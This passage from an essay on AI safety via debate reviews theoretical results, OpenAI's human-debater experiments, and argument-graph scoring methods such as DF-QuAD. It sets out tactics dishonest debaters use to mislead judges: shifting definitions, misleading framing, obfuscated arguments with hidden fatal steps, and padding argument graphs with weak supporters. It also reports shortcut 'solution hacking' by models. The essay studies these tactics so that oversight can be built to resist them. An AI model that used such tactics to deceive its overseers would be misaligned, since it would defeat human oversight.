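More generally, suppose a debater says that k reasons hold and that any m of them are enough to support the conclusion. If the conclusion fails, at least k − m + 1 of the reasons are false, so a reason picked at random is false with probability at least (k − m + 1)/k. The first two rows of the table follow Li and colleagues' example, and the last two are invented for comparison.

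| What the debater says | False claims needed to overturn the conclusion | Chance that one random pick finds a false claim, if the conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and 50 are enough | 17 of the 66 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and 50 are needed | 1 of the 50 | at least 2% |
| All ten reasons hold, and six are enough | 5 of the 10 | at least 50% |
| All ten steps hold, and all ten are needed | 1 of the 10 | at least 10% |

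Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity (ρ), a quantity from complexity theory. In cases like these, ρ is one divided by the probability in the last column, so it is about 4 in the first row and 50 in the second. The protocol sets a maximum ρ for every round. In a debate of d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and he can repeat the debate to improve his chances. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching the false answer at least once. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 970,000 checks.

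They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, where the debaters can ask for verdicts but can't inspect how the judge reaches them. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Dependent chains do badly here because every step is necessary. A ten-step chain has a ρ of 10, while a list of ten reasons of which any six are enough has a ρ of 2. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece needs a fuzzy human judgment. That seems right for a chain of ten plausible guesses but wrong for a mathematical proof. The prover can nest the steps in small groups to stay under the limit, but this doesn't improve Bob's chance of finding a single false step by luck.

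The protocol also assumes much of what a judge of loose claims would want it to provide. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a way to reject any set of subclaims that the rule doesn't fit. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check the fit. A list of irrelevant claims would fail this check. Ten papers that all reanalyse one dataset should fail too, but a judge might count them as ten separate reasons. Li and colleagues proved a theorem but ran no debates with people or AI models.

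### What happened with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for debate rules that would work in practice, using people in place of AI debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong and how they changed the rules. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

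The first debates were free-form, and they didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the ice had a varying density. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and asked a question of its own to gain time. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most compelling point.

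A dishonest debater could also frame the puzzle misleadingly, breaking it down in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Results were worse when the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking this case than when it had a case of its own. The team therefore had both sides present their arguments at the same time and then attack each other's.

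This failure matters for telling chains from lists because the dishonest argument's claims were true and, unlike those in a gallop, seemed to fit together. The fault was in how the debater had divided up the problem. The recursive rules let the honest debater object to the argument's overall structure instead of to any single claim.

The rules Barnes and colleagues settled on required each argument to have two to four supporting claims and fit within 250 characters. Each side then had another 250 characters for objections. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The judge could read earlier rounds for context but ruled mainly on the last, assuming that exactly one debater was trying to be honest and helpful.

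A 250-character cap leaves almost no room for a Gish gallop, but also little room to define anything, which led to a new failure.

### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

With so little space, debaters had to use ambiguous phrases, and the dishonest debater could choose the meaning later. In the pattern Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater claims that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. The debater adopts the first reading if the opponent disputes X, and the second if the opponent disputes the inference. Recursive debate is prone to this trick because each round covers only one part of the argument.

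In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't show that the ice and air together displace more, so the spill doesn't follow. If it means the ice and air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the whole doesn't sink lower, because the air has left. Honest debaters could try to explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably.

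Their solution was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after it wrote the ambiguous sentence. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose a definition that avoids the attack. In the iceberg debate, the question would be whether "displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. The honest debater then attacks whichever part of the argument the answer makes false. If different copies contradict each other or refuse to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction or the refusal.

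A simpler example from Barnes and colleagues concerns prime numbers. A debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, though there are eight. When pressed, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, this last claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has already counted 5 in the lower range, so the total of five no longer follows. If "between" excludes 5, the total follows but the claim is false. In their example, the debater answers that "between" means greater than 5, and the opponent disputes the count. If the debater had included 5, the opponent would have disputed the inference instead.

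Copying an AI system is easy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes the same move as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate before asking it whether a statement is true. If one AI system plays both sides of the perpetual-motion debate, a copy of the inventor that has forgotten the box may readily agree that perpetual motion is impossible.

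Nobody can copy a person, so the OpenAI team designed substitutes for copying. In one, the debaters go back to an earlier round when an answer surprises the questioner, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could go back repeatedly. In another, which the team hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question without having heard the rest of the debate.

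Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they didn't report a success rate to compare with the 90% target. They also worried about training AI systems under these rules. Each debater has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent's copies while agreeing with its own, even though all of them are copies of the same system, and the team suspected that the game has no stable solution. They left open the problem of arguments too large or confusing for either debater to find the flaw.

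The judge also needs to know what to conclude when a debate stops early. Abram Demski asked for a rule in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), and Christiano's answer began with the case where no time remains, in which the judge should make a best guess. Barnes and colleagues told judges that if a debate ended early because no challenged objections remained, they should assume that the objections made so far would probably have succeeded and that there were no other obvious ones, though Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with better odds than that, so the raising of an objection is weak evidence that it has merit.

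### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much is left for the judge to check when the debaters do the narrowing. This measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to reach the right answer every time. The length of the transcript doesn't count, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

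Their main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a small extension: for each length of question, the judge may also use a fixed hint of polynomial length. The theorem states:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here f is a yes-or-no problem, n is the length of the question in bits, and DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of f. Debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of bits the judge inspects grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of n.

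The proof has the judge rule on one step. Suppose a circuit of s two-input logic gates can run the judge's procedure for reading and deciding a debate. Instead of the judge running the procedure, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. For 1,024 gates, the total is 13 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, though it involves no questions to earlier copies.

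One claim is that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit of the question, since log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, and the number needed may be higher. If the judge's procedure takes a trillion gates, the method needs about 43 queries. That is still very few, so the correction doesn't weaken the case for debate much.

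A single step is harder to judge when it is an argument rather than a bit. A judge checking a logic gate has a complete table of right answers, but there is no such table for whether an expert consensus justifies great confidence in a physical law, and the judge may need an afternoon for that one query. A bit also means the same thing wherever it appears, while the iceberg debate depended on a phrase that nobody could interpret without its context. The OpenAI judges sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand the last one.

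The theorem also assumes that both debaters know the judge's circuit and have unlimited computing power, so that one can write out the whole computation and the other can always find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters are limited, or when nobody can see inside the judge, as with a large language model. They also ask whether debates between real models need as few queries as the theory predicts. For now, the result is good evidence that the judge's part can stay short in a long debate, but it doesn't tell us how difficult that part would be.

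### Does debate need decomposition?

Recursive debate rests on "factored cognition", the hypothesis that people can handle hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski argues that debate might be worth having even if the hypothesis is false. Rohin Shah, one of Kenton's co-authors on the study of weak AI judges, answered him at length in the comments.

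Shah points out that debate needs only a weak form of the hypothesis. A suitable tree of subclaims has to exist, the debaters rather than the judge have to find it, and the judge has to be able to check each claim given the ones below it. Demski thinks even this requires the judge to behave strangely, by accepting claims about enormous computations until somebody refutes them, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. He would prefer the judge to assess each contribution on its merits.

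His alternative relies on "defeaters", explanations of why a proposal or argument is bad. He assumes that every bad argument has one. In his example, somebody finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the office is too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive reply and loses two when the opponent makes one, so a beaten debater should prefer conceding to bluffing.

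Shah's main reply is that this can't work if every argument, honest or dishonest, has some convincing answer, because then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski largely accepted this and withdrew much of his case for the scoring rule, though he still hoped that convincing lies would be harder to find than honest replies. His version also doesn't require anyone to commit to an inference, which is the requirement that makes loose claims do badly in recursive debate. A list that impresses the judge therefore earns its point until the opponent finds a way to discredit it.

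Demski's stronger objection is that a dishonest debater may refuse to follow the other side's tree. He imagines an honest debater who says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent says that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the honest debater's steps is wrong, the opponent says it doesn't know, since the mistake may lie deep in a huge argument. It then asks which of its own steps is wrong. If the debate follows the opponent's tree, the opponent can defend each false sum with another false sum and never reach a claim that the judge can check.

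The remedy is to make each side dispute something specific in the other's argument. Shah argues that under this rule, an honest debater who goes first and has a finite argument tree always wins, because each dispute moves one level closer to something the judge can verify. Demski notes that the OpenAI rules don't guarantee this, since a dishonest debater can pursue a dispute about its own argument instead. Shah replies that the debate could explore both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work.

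That would stop the trick with the sums if the debate could go on for as long as necessary. Shah agrees that the case is less clear when the number of rounds is limited, because some honest arguments will be too long to finish. Some true answers also have no argument to support them. If Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, no tree of subclaims could establish it today. Shah replies that the debate should then reach the conclusion "nobody knows", and that an opponent who insists that Plato ate fish will fail when challenged to show it.

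## The view that arguments should be mapped and their links scored

Argument mapping keeps the whole argument, unlike recursive debate, which follows one disputed claim at a time and sets the rest aside. Usually a language model turns the transcript into an argument graph, a diagram in which each point is a claim and each arrow shows that one claim supports or attacks another. A fixed formula then computes a score for the conclusion.

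The graph lets a judge see how an argument's claims connect without mastering its content. A dependent chain appears as a long path ending at the conclusion, while most claims in a Gish gallop either link directly to the conclusion, with no other claims supporting them, or don't connect to it at all. The formula also always gives the same graph the same score, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges could reach a different verdict on a second reading. Anyone who disagrees with a score can find the claim or rating responsible, change it and recompute the score.

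### From a transcript to a score

Mapping an argument and scoring its links takes four stages, shown here with the earlier ferry argument and invented ratings. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) is a recent framework of this kind for debates.

| Stage | In the ferry argument | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claims | The ferry never sails in fog; there is fog this morning; the ferry is at the quay; the parcel is on the island | The model counts one claim in two wordings as two claims, or misses an unstated one, such as that no other boat took the parcel |
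| Find the links | The first two claims support the third, which supports the fourth | The model adds a link that the debater never made, or leaves out one that the conclusion needs |
| Rate the claims | 0.9 for the rule about fog, 0.6 for fog this morning | The model gives a confident falsehood a high rating |
| Combine the ratings | The formula gives a score for the parcel being on the island | The formula treats two premises that need each other as two separate reasons |

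Later stages don't correct earlier mistakes. If the model lists one source, worded ten ways, as ten claims, the formula will count it ten times, however accurately the model links and rates them. The chance of missing at least one link also grows with the length of the chain. If a model finds each link with 90% probability and its mistakes are independent, it will find every link in a ten-link chain only about 35% of the time.

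### How DF-QuAD combines the ratings

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") among the most popular combination rules of its type. Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help people choose between options. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses it in its main experiments.

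Every claim starts with a base score between 0 and 1, its rating before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. If no arrows point at a claim, its strength is its base score. The rule begins with these claims and works towards the conclusion. For a claim with supporters of strength s₁ to sₙ and attackers of strength a₁ to aₘ, it first combines each side:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

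A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

A side with no members counts as 0. The rule then moves the claim's base score, b, according to the difference:

- If S is greater than A, the claim's strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A).
- If A is greater than S, it is b − b(A − S).
- If they are equal, it stays at b.

Support therefore moves a claim's strength part of the way to 1, and attack moves it part of the way to 0. If the strengths were probabilities and the supporters were independent, S would be the probability that at least one supporter is true. This makes sense when any one supporter would be enough, but a dependent chain needs all of its claims to be true.

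Rago and colleagues illustrate DF-QuAD with a choice between letting a building's managers or the people in its dining room control the room's ventilation. User control scores 0.95 until somebody objects that careless users could cause losses. The objection lowers the score to 0.675 under an older rule, QuAD, and to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. QuAD averages the attacked score and the supported score as soon as any attacker appears. With a base score of 0.5, which fits their figures, even an objection of almost no strength would cut 0.95 to about 0.72. DF-QuAD removes this discontinuity. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) still uses QuAD, so in a real contest a debater could cut a strong claim's score by nearly a quarter with a trivial objection.

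### Ten weak supporters

Suppose the conclusion has a base score of 0.5, no attackers, and ten supporters of strength 0.2. Then S = 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the conclusion's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.95.

That is reasonable if the ten reasons are independent. One supporter of strength 0.2 raises the conclusion's score from 0.5 to 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying ten such odds together would give 98%, so DF-QuAD is more cautious here. But if all ten supporters restate the same reason, the score should be 0.6.

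Completely refuting one supporting claim lowers the conclusion's score only to 0.93. The opponent does better to attack the conclusion directly, for example by explaining why none of the ten claims bears on it. If that objection has a strength of 0.9, the score falls to just under 0.5, and the debater can't raise it above 0.55 by adding more weak claims, because S cannot exceed 1. DF-QuAD therefore limits how much a debater can gain by piling up weak claims against one strong objection, provided the model that rates the claims gives that objection a high strength.

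Another popular rule, quadratic energy, has no such limit. It adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total, E. If E is positive, the claim moves E²/(1 + E²) of the way from its base score to 1. Ten supporters of strength 0.2 raise the score to 0.90 if there is no attacker and to 0.77 if there is one of strength 0.9. With thirty supporters, the score against the same attacker is 0.98.

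In DF-QuAD, a single supporter of strength 1 raises the combined strength of its side to the maximum, as Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) likewise finds that one supporter or attacker with a base score near 1 almost decides the result, whatever the base score of the claim it supports or attacks. Because of this weakness, a debater could win with one false claim that the model rates too highly.

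Under DF-QuAD, adding a supporting argument never lowers the score of the claim it supports, so a debater risks nothing by adding another weak one. Rago and colleagues point out that users can adjust ratings or add arguments until an option gets the score they want. They consider this useful in engineering design but warn against it where manipulation could be a problem. Manipulation could be a problem when AI systems are trained to win debates.

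### A chain of four claims

Suppose four claims form a chain, each supporting the next, and each has a base score of 0.5. The last column shows the probability that every claim so far is true, if the claims are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true.

| Claim | DF-QuAD calculation | Strength | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | base score only | 0.50 | 50% |
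| Second | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Third | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.88 | 13% |
| Fourth | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 | 0.94 | 6% |

DF-QuAD gives the last claim a score of 0.94, but four independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, are all true only 6% of the time. The score in this example is exactly one minus that probability, so each additional uncertain step raises the conclusion's score when it should lower it.

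Refutation also has too little effect. If the opponent completely refutes the first claim, its strength drops to 0, and the other three score 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88. The conclusion loses only 0.06, although a chain with a false first step gives it no support. Quadratic energy inflates scores less, giving the fourth claim 0.64, but that is still above its starting score of 0.5.

DF-QuAD doesn't define a base score as the probability that a chain holds. A rising score would be correct if each claim in the chain were plausible on its own and the claim before it were extra evidence. But the graph uses the same arrow whether a claim is some evidence for the next one or the next one depends on it entirely.

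### A link that means "all of these are required"

A graph therefore needs a second type of support link, for premises that the conclusion needs together. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) has a suitable way to score them. It rates an argument from the assumptions it rests on, either by multiplying their strengths or by taking the lowest one.

For the chain of four claims at 0.5, the product is 0.06 and the minimum is 0.5. If the strengths are probabilities and the claims are independent, the product is the probability that all four are true. The minimum is an upper limit on that probability, whether or not the claims are independent, because all four can't be more likely to be true than the least likely one. Under either method, refuting one required claim brings the argument's score to 0, and adding another required claim never raises it.

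But this can penalise a debater for explaining. Suppose one debater asserts that the ferry is at the quay, and the model rates the assertion 0.7. The other gives the rule about fog, rated 0.9, and the fog this morning, rated 0.6. The product is 0.54, so the debater who gave reasons scores lower. To treat them equally, the model has to work out what the bare assertion depends on and rate those premises too, or give unsupported assertions little credit.

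Someone also has to decide which type each link is. Four necessary premises scored at 0.5 each give a combined support of 0.94 if the model labels them as separate reasons, but 0.06 if it labels them as required. The debater making the argument would want the first label, and the opponent would want the second. The judge could settle the dispute with the deletion test, but that test requires the kind of judgement that mapping was meant to make easier.

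### Argumentative language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used DF-QuAD to decide whether claims were true. A language model wrote one argument for each claim and one against it, then rated both from 0% to 100%. DF-QuAD computed the claim's strength, and anything above 0.5 counted as true. In another version, the model also wrote one argument for and one against each of its first two arguments.

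Under the rating prompt, the model gave each argument one number for both whether it was true and how well it supported or refuted the claim. A true but barely relevant argument could get the same rating as a relevant but doubtful one. Because the link has no score of its own, a user who disagrees with a rating can't tell whether it reflects doubt about the argument's truth or about its link to the claim.

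Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need strategic reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam problems (MedClaim). They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking the model for its confidence, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The table shows accuracy for the two GPT-4o models, using the version of the method with one argument on each side.

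| Model and claims | Chain-of-thought | Graph, with the model's own base score for the claim | Graph, with a base score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The graph did about as well as chain-of-thought when the model first rated the claim itself. Accuracy was usually lower when the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the result depended only on the arguments. Much of the method's accuracy therefore came from the model's initial rating of the claim.

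One of their examples, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows how this happens. The supporting argument is rated 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. If DF-QuAD produced that score, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments raised it by only about 0.04. If it had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have ended at 0.58.

Freedman and colleagues defend their method more because people can explain and correct its verdicts than because it is accurate. The arguments and ratings in the graph determine the verdict, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one case, the graph wrongly classed a claim as false because the model had rated an attacking argument 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can cut its rating to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. This would help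 a human judge in a debate, who could find and check the few ratings that most affect the verdict.

They also prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument in a claim's favour, or raising the rating of one, never lowers the claim's score. Someone correcting the model would want this guarantee, but it also lets a debater pad a claim with supporting arguments without risking a lower score. Their experiments couldn't show whether padding works, because the model wrote at most one supporter and one attacker for any claim, and no opponent tried to manipulate the graph.

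### Recording what each step depends on

Mathematical solutions are easier to map than debates because their steps usually come in order and each depends on a few earlier ones. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models record those dependencies before checking each step.

They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. If any premise is removed, the step can't be verified, which is the "all required" link that DF-QuAD lacks. A model first lists the premises of every step. It then checks each step by itself for mathematical errors and against its premises for logical errors, without access to the rest of the solution. Finally, a search through the graph finds accumulation errors, the paper's term for steps that are valid in themselves but rest on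 a faulty premise.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions to problems from four collections. Some reached the right answer, others reached the wrong one, and GPT-4o made a third group by inserting errors into correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. When two of the authors checked 71 of its labels, they disagreed with 4 on premises and 5 on errors. As a baseline, each model classified every step after reading the question and the whole solution up to that point. The table shows average accuracy with that baseline and with premises the model had identified for itself.

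| Checking model | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (competition problems) | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% → 65% | 60% → 55% | 55% → 59% | 59% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% → 81% | 68% → 77% | 63% → 74% | 62% → 79% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 80% | 67% → 76% | 69% → 73% | 69% → 79% |

The largest improvement was on accumulation errors. Among GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of these errors when given the full context and 58% when using its premise links. GPT-4o went from 13% to 45%. This is good evidence that a record of dependencies helps a model detect when a later step has lost its support, which a debate judge needs to do after every successful rebuttal.

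The method usually made models worse at recognising entirely correct solutions. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct MATH solutions, for example, fell from 96% to 78%. In a debate, an honest debater would have to defend more sound steps against false alarms. The errors that GPT-4o had inserted were easier to find than the ones Llama had made naturally, so tests with planted errors can overstate a checker's accuracy.

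Mukherjee and colleagues measured how accurately language models found links between reasoning steps, which few studies of argument graphs do. On MATH problems, GPT-4o found 90% of the links in the reference labels, but only 69% of the links it proposed were correct. Models proposed more false links when asked about each pair of steps separately, often because they labeled indirect dependencies as direct.

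Mukherjee and colleagues care most about finding every link when checking mathematics, because an extra premise does little harm while a missing one can make a step impossible to verify. Extra links can do more harm when judging a debate. If nearly a third of a model's links are wrong, the model could connect unrelated claims and make a list look like a chain. Under an "all required" rule, a false link would also let the opponent defeat a sound argument by refuting a claim the argument never relied on.

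### Extracting a chain from an opponent's speeches

Debate speeches don't come as numbered steps, so *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three prompts to extract an opponent's reasoning with a language model. With the first, the model turns the main claims into short logical statements, such as Cause(A, B), Supports(A, B) or Negate(P), and leaves out rhetoric and filler. With the second, it arranges these into a chain of reasoning in ordinary language and marks where claims support or contradict each other. With the third, it looks for contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisation. The model examines everything the opponent has said so far, so it can catch contradictions between speeches.

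R-Debater uses the resulting list of flaws to write its rebuttal, not to score the debate. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the system on 32 debates, and 20 experienced debaters preferred its debates to those of rival systems in over 75% of comparisons. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, which also retrieves evidence and arguments from a library of past debates, but it doesn't measure how accurately the system reconstructs an opponent's argument.

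The second prompt would be risky for a judge because it asks for a "coherent" chain of reasoning. If a speaker has made ten loose claims, the model may invent connections between them and give the judge a better argument than the speaker made. A debater loses little by attacking a strengthened version of an opponent's argument, but a judge who scored that version would be crediting the speaker with the model's work. A safer prompt would tell the model to leave claims unconnected unless the speaker had connected them.

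### Sound steps that don't establish the answer

Even an accurate graph may not show that an argument never established its conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solution hacking, in which a solution to a science problem reaches the correct answer by a shortcut, such as guessing or trying candidates, instead of by the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The paper's detector found it in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

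In one example, a model has to identify a thallium salt given that it is 81% thallium by mass. It recalls thallium sulphate, correctly calculates that the figure fits, and gives that answer, which is right. But it never checks thallium carbonate, which is 87% thallium, or thallium nitrate, which is 77%. Its steps therefore show that the sulphate fits the evidence without ruling out the other salts.

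Ren and colleagues tested an ordinary step checker, which looks for errors in individual steps, on 109 shortcut solutions and 117 honest ones, all with correct answers. It flagged 85% of the shortcut solutions, but it also flagged 53% of the honest ones for local slips. They put its precision, the share of flagged solutions that really were shortcuts, at about 42%, although the two flag rates imply about 60% on this sample. At either figure, a flag is weak evidence of a shortcut, so checking steps for errors is a poor way to tell whether a solution has shown what it was supposed to show.

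Some of these shortcuts would be good arguments in a debate. Another problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. The model estimates their size, tests nearby numbers for primality, and multiplies candidates until it finds a match. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. A debate judge only needs to know whether the answer is right, and the match proves it, because a number has only one set of prime factors. The thallium solution is more worrying because it leaves a gap in the evidence.

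They also built a detector that looks for shortcuts directly. It takes a majority vote of three strong models, which are given instructions based on experts' judgements. It agreed with the experts on 75% of solutions, missed 39% of the shortcuts they had identified, and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest solutions. An earlier version, which used one model, tended to judge whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the solver had done the work. In one case, the model accepted a solution's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the expert found that the number equals 23² × 1,867.

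A graph with "all required" links could expose the gap in the thallium argument. It would include the claim that no other candidate salt is 81% thallium, and nothing in the solution would support that claim. But the solution doesn't state the claim, so the model drawing the graph needs enough knowledge of chemistry to identify it as a missing premise. The detector also did worst in chemistry, finding only 44% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed.

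## The view that structure cannot show whether an argument is sound

On the sceptical view, a judge who has worked out exactly how an argument's claims depend on one another still doesn't know whether to believe the conclusion, since a dependent chain can lead to a false conclusion and a list of separate reasons can be good evidence for a true one.

One reply to this view is that in recursive debate, the opponent will lead the judge to any false step in a chain. The researchers who developed the rules of recursive debate then found that the opponent often doesn't know where the false step is.

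### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments with human debaters and physics puzzles, a team at OpenAI changed the debate rules to stop evasion, misleading framing and shifting definitions. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

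An obfuscated argument is invalid because of a few bad steps, but it has so many steps that checking at random is unlikely to find a bad one. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the bad steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

To build one, a debater takes an answer that may be false and picks a related subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help prove the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process with the subclaim as the new answer. An opponent who knows that the original answer is wrong can deduce that either the subclaim or the inference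 is wrong, but doesn't know which. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims to reason from.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number, is prime. It isn't, and a quick test shows this without finding any factors. The honest debater reports the result and proves in two steps that the test works: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it rejects a number. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't always tell which, because a debater who could would be able to find the factors by repeating the process, and that is too hard for either side. The dishonest debater makes the same objection to the honest proof,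 saying that one of its two steps must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that there isn't one, but failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. In the physics debates, they found no comparable way to discredit the dishonest argument.

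### What the judge sees

In either case, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says a mistake is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument. The other says it probably contains a mistake but can't point to one. If the judge picks a step and checks it, the step is always right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can share features that might have given dishonest ones away. One such feature is that nobody would have reached the conclusion by the route the argument takes. An honest expert may have reached a true conclusion by intuition and shortcuts, and must then construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. Another is that the argument is long and fails if any of its many steps fails. Two honest arguments about the physics puzzles already had around 30 claims each when less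 than half of the argument had been expanded. The largest disagreement over a claim at the bottom of either argument was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. To favour the honest side on such a claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

This is good evidence that people can build false arguments that look like honest ones, and mathematicians have sometimes believed false proofs for years. It is weaker evidence about how often AI debaters would do so. In free-form debates, the dishonest side also used this tactic, but the benefit was less clear because that side could use cruder tactics, such as ambiguity or changing the subject.

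### What random checks can find

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and there is time to check 20. If nobody knows where to look, the chance of finding the bad step is 2%. A judge who started at even odds between a sound argument and one with a single bad step, and who found no error in the 20 steps checked, should therefore be only 50.5% confident that the argument is sound.

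The result is very different if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. The table assumes that the argument has 1,000 steps, that 20 of them are checked at random, and that before the check the argument is equally likely to be fully sound or to have the stated number of bad steps.

| Bad steps needed to overturn the conclusion | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Confidence that the argument is sound if all 20 pass |
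|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | 88% | 89% |
| 250 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A dependent chain belongs in the first row. A large collection of independent reasons belongs near the bottom, because the argument fails only if most of them are wrong. It is therefore much easier to verify by sampling than a chain of the same length. A judge who prefers chains on principle will prefer the arguments that are hardest to check.

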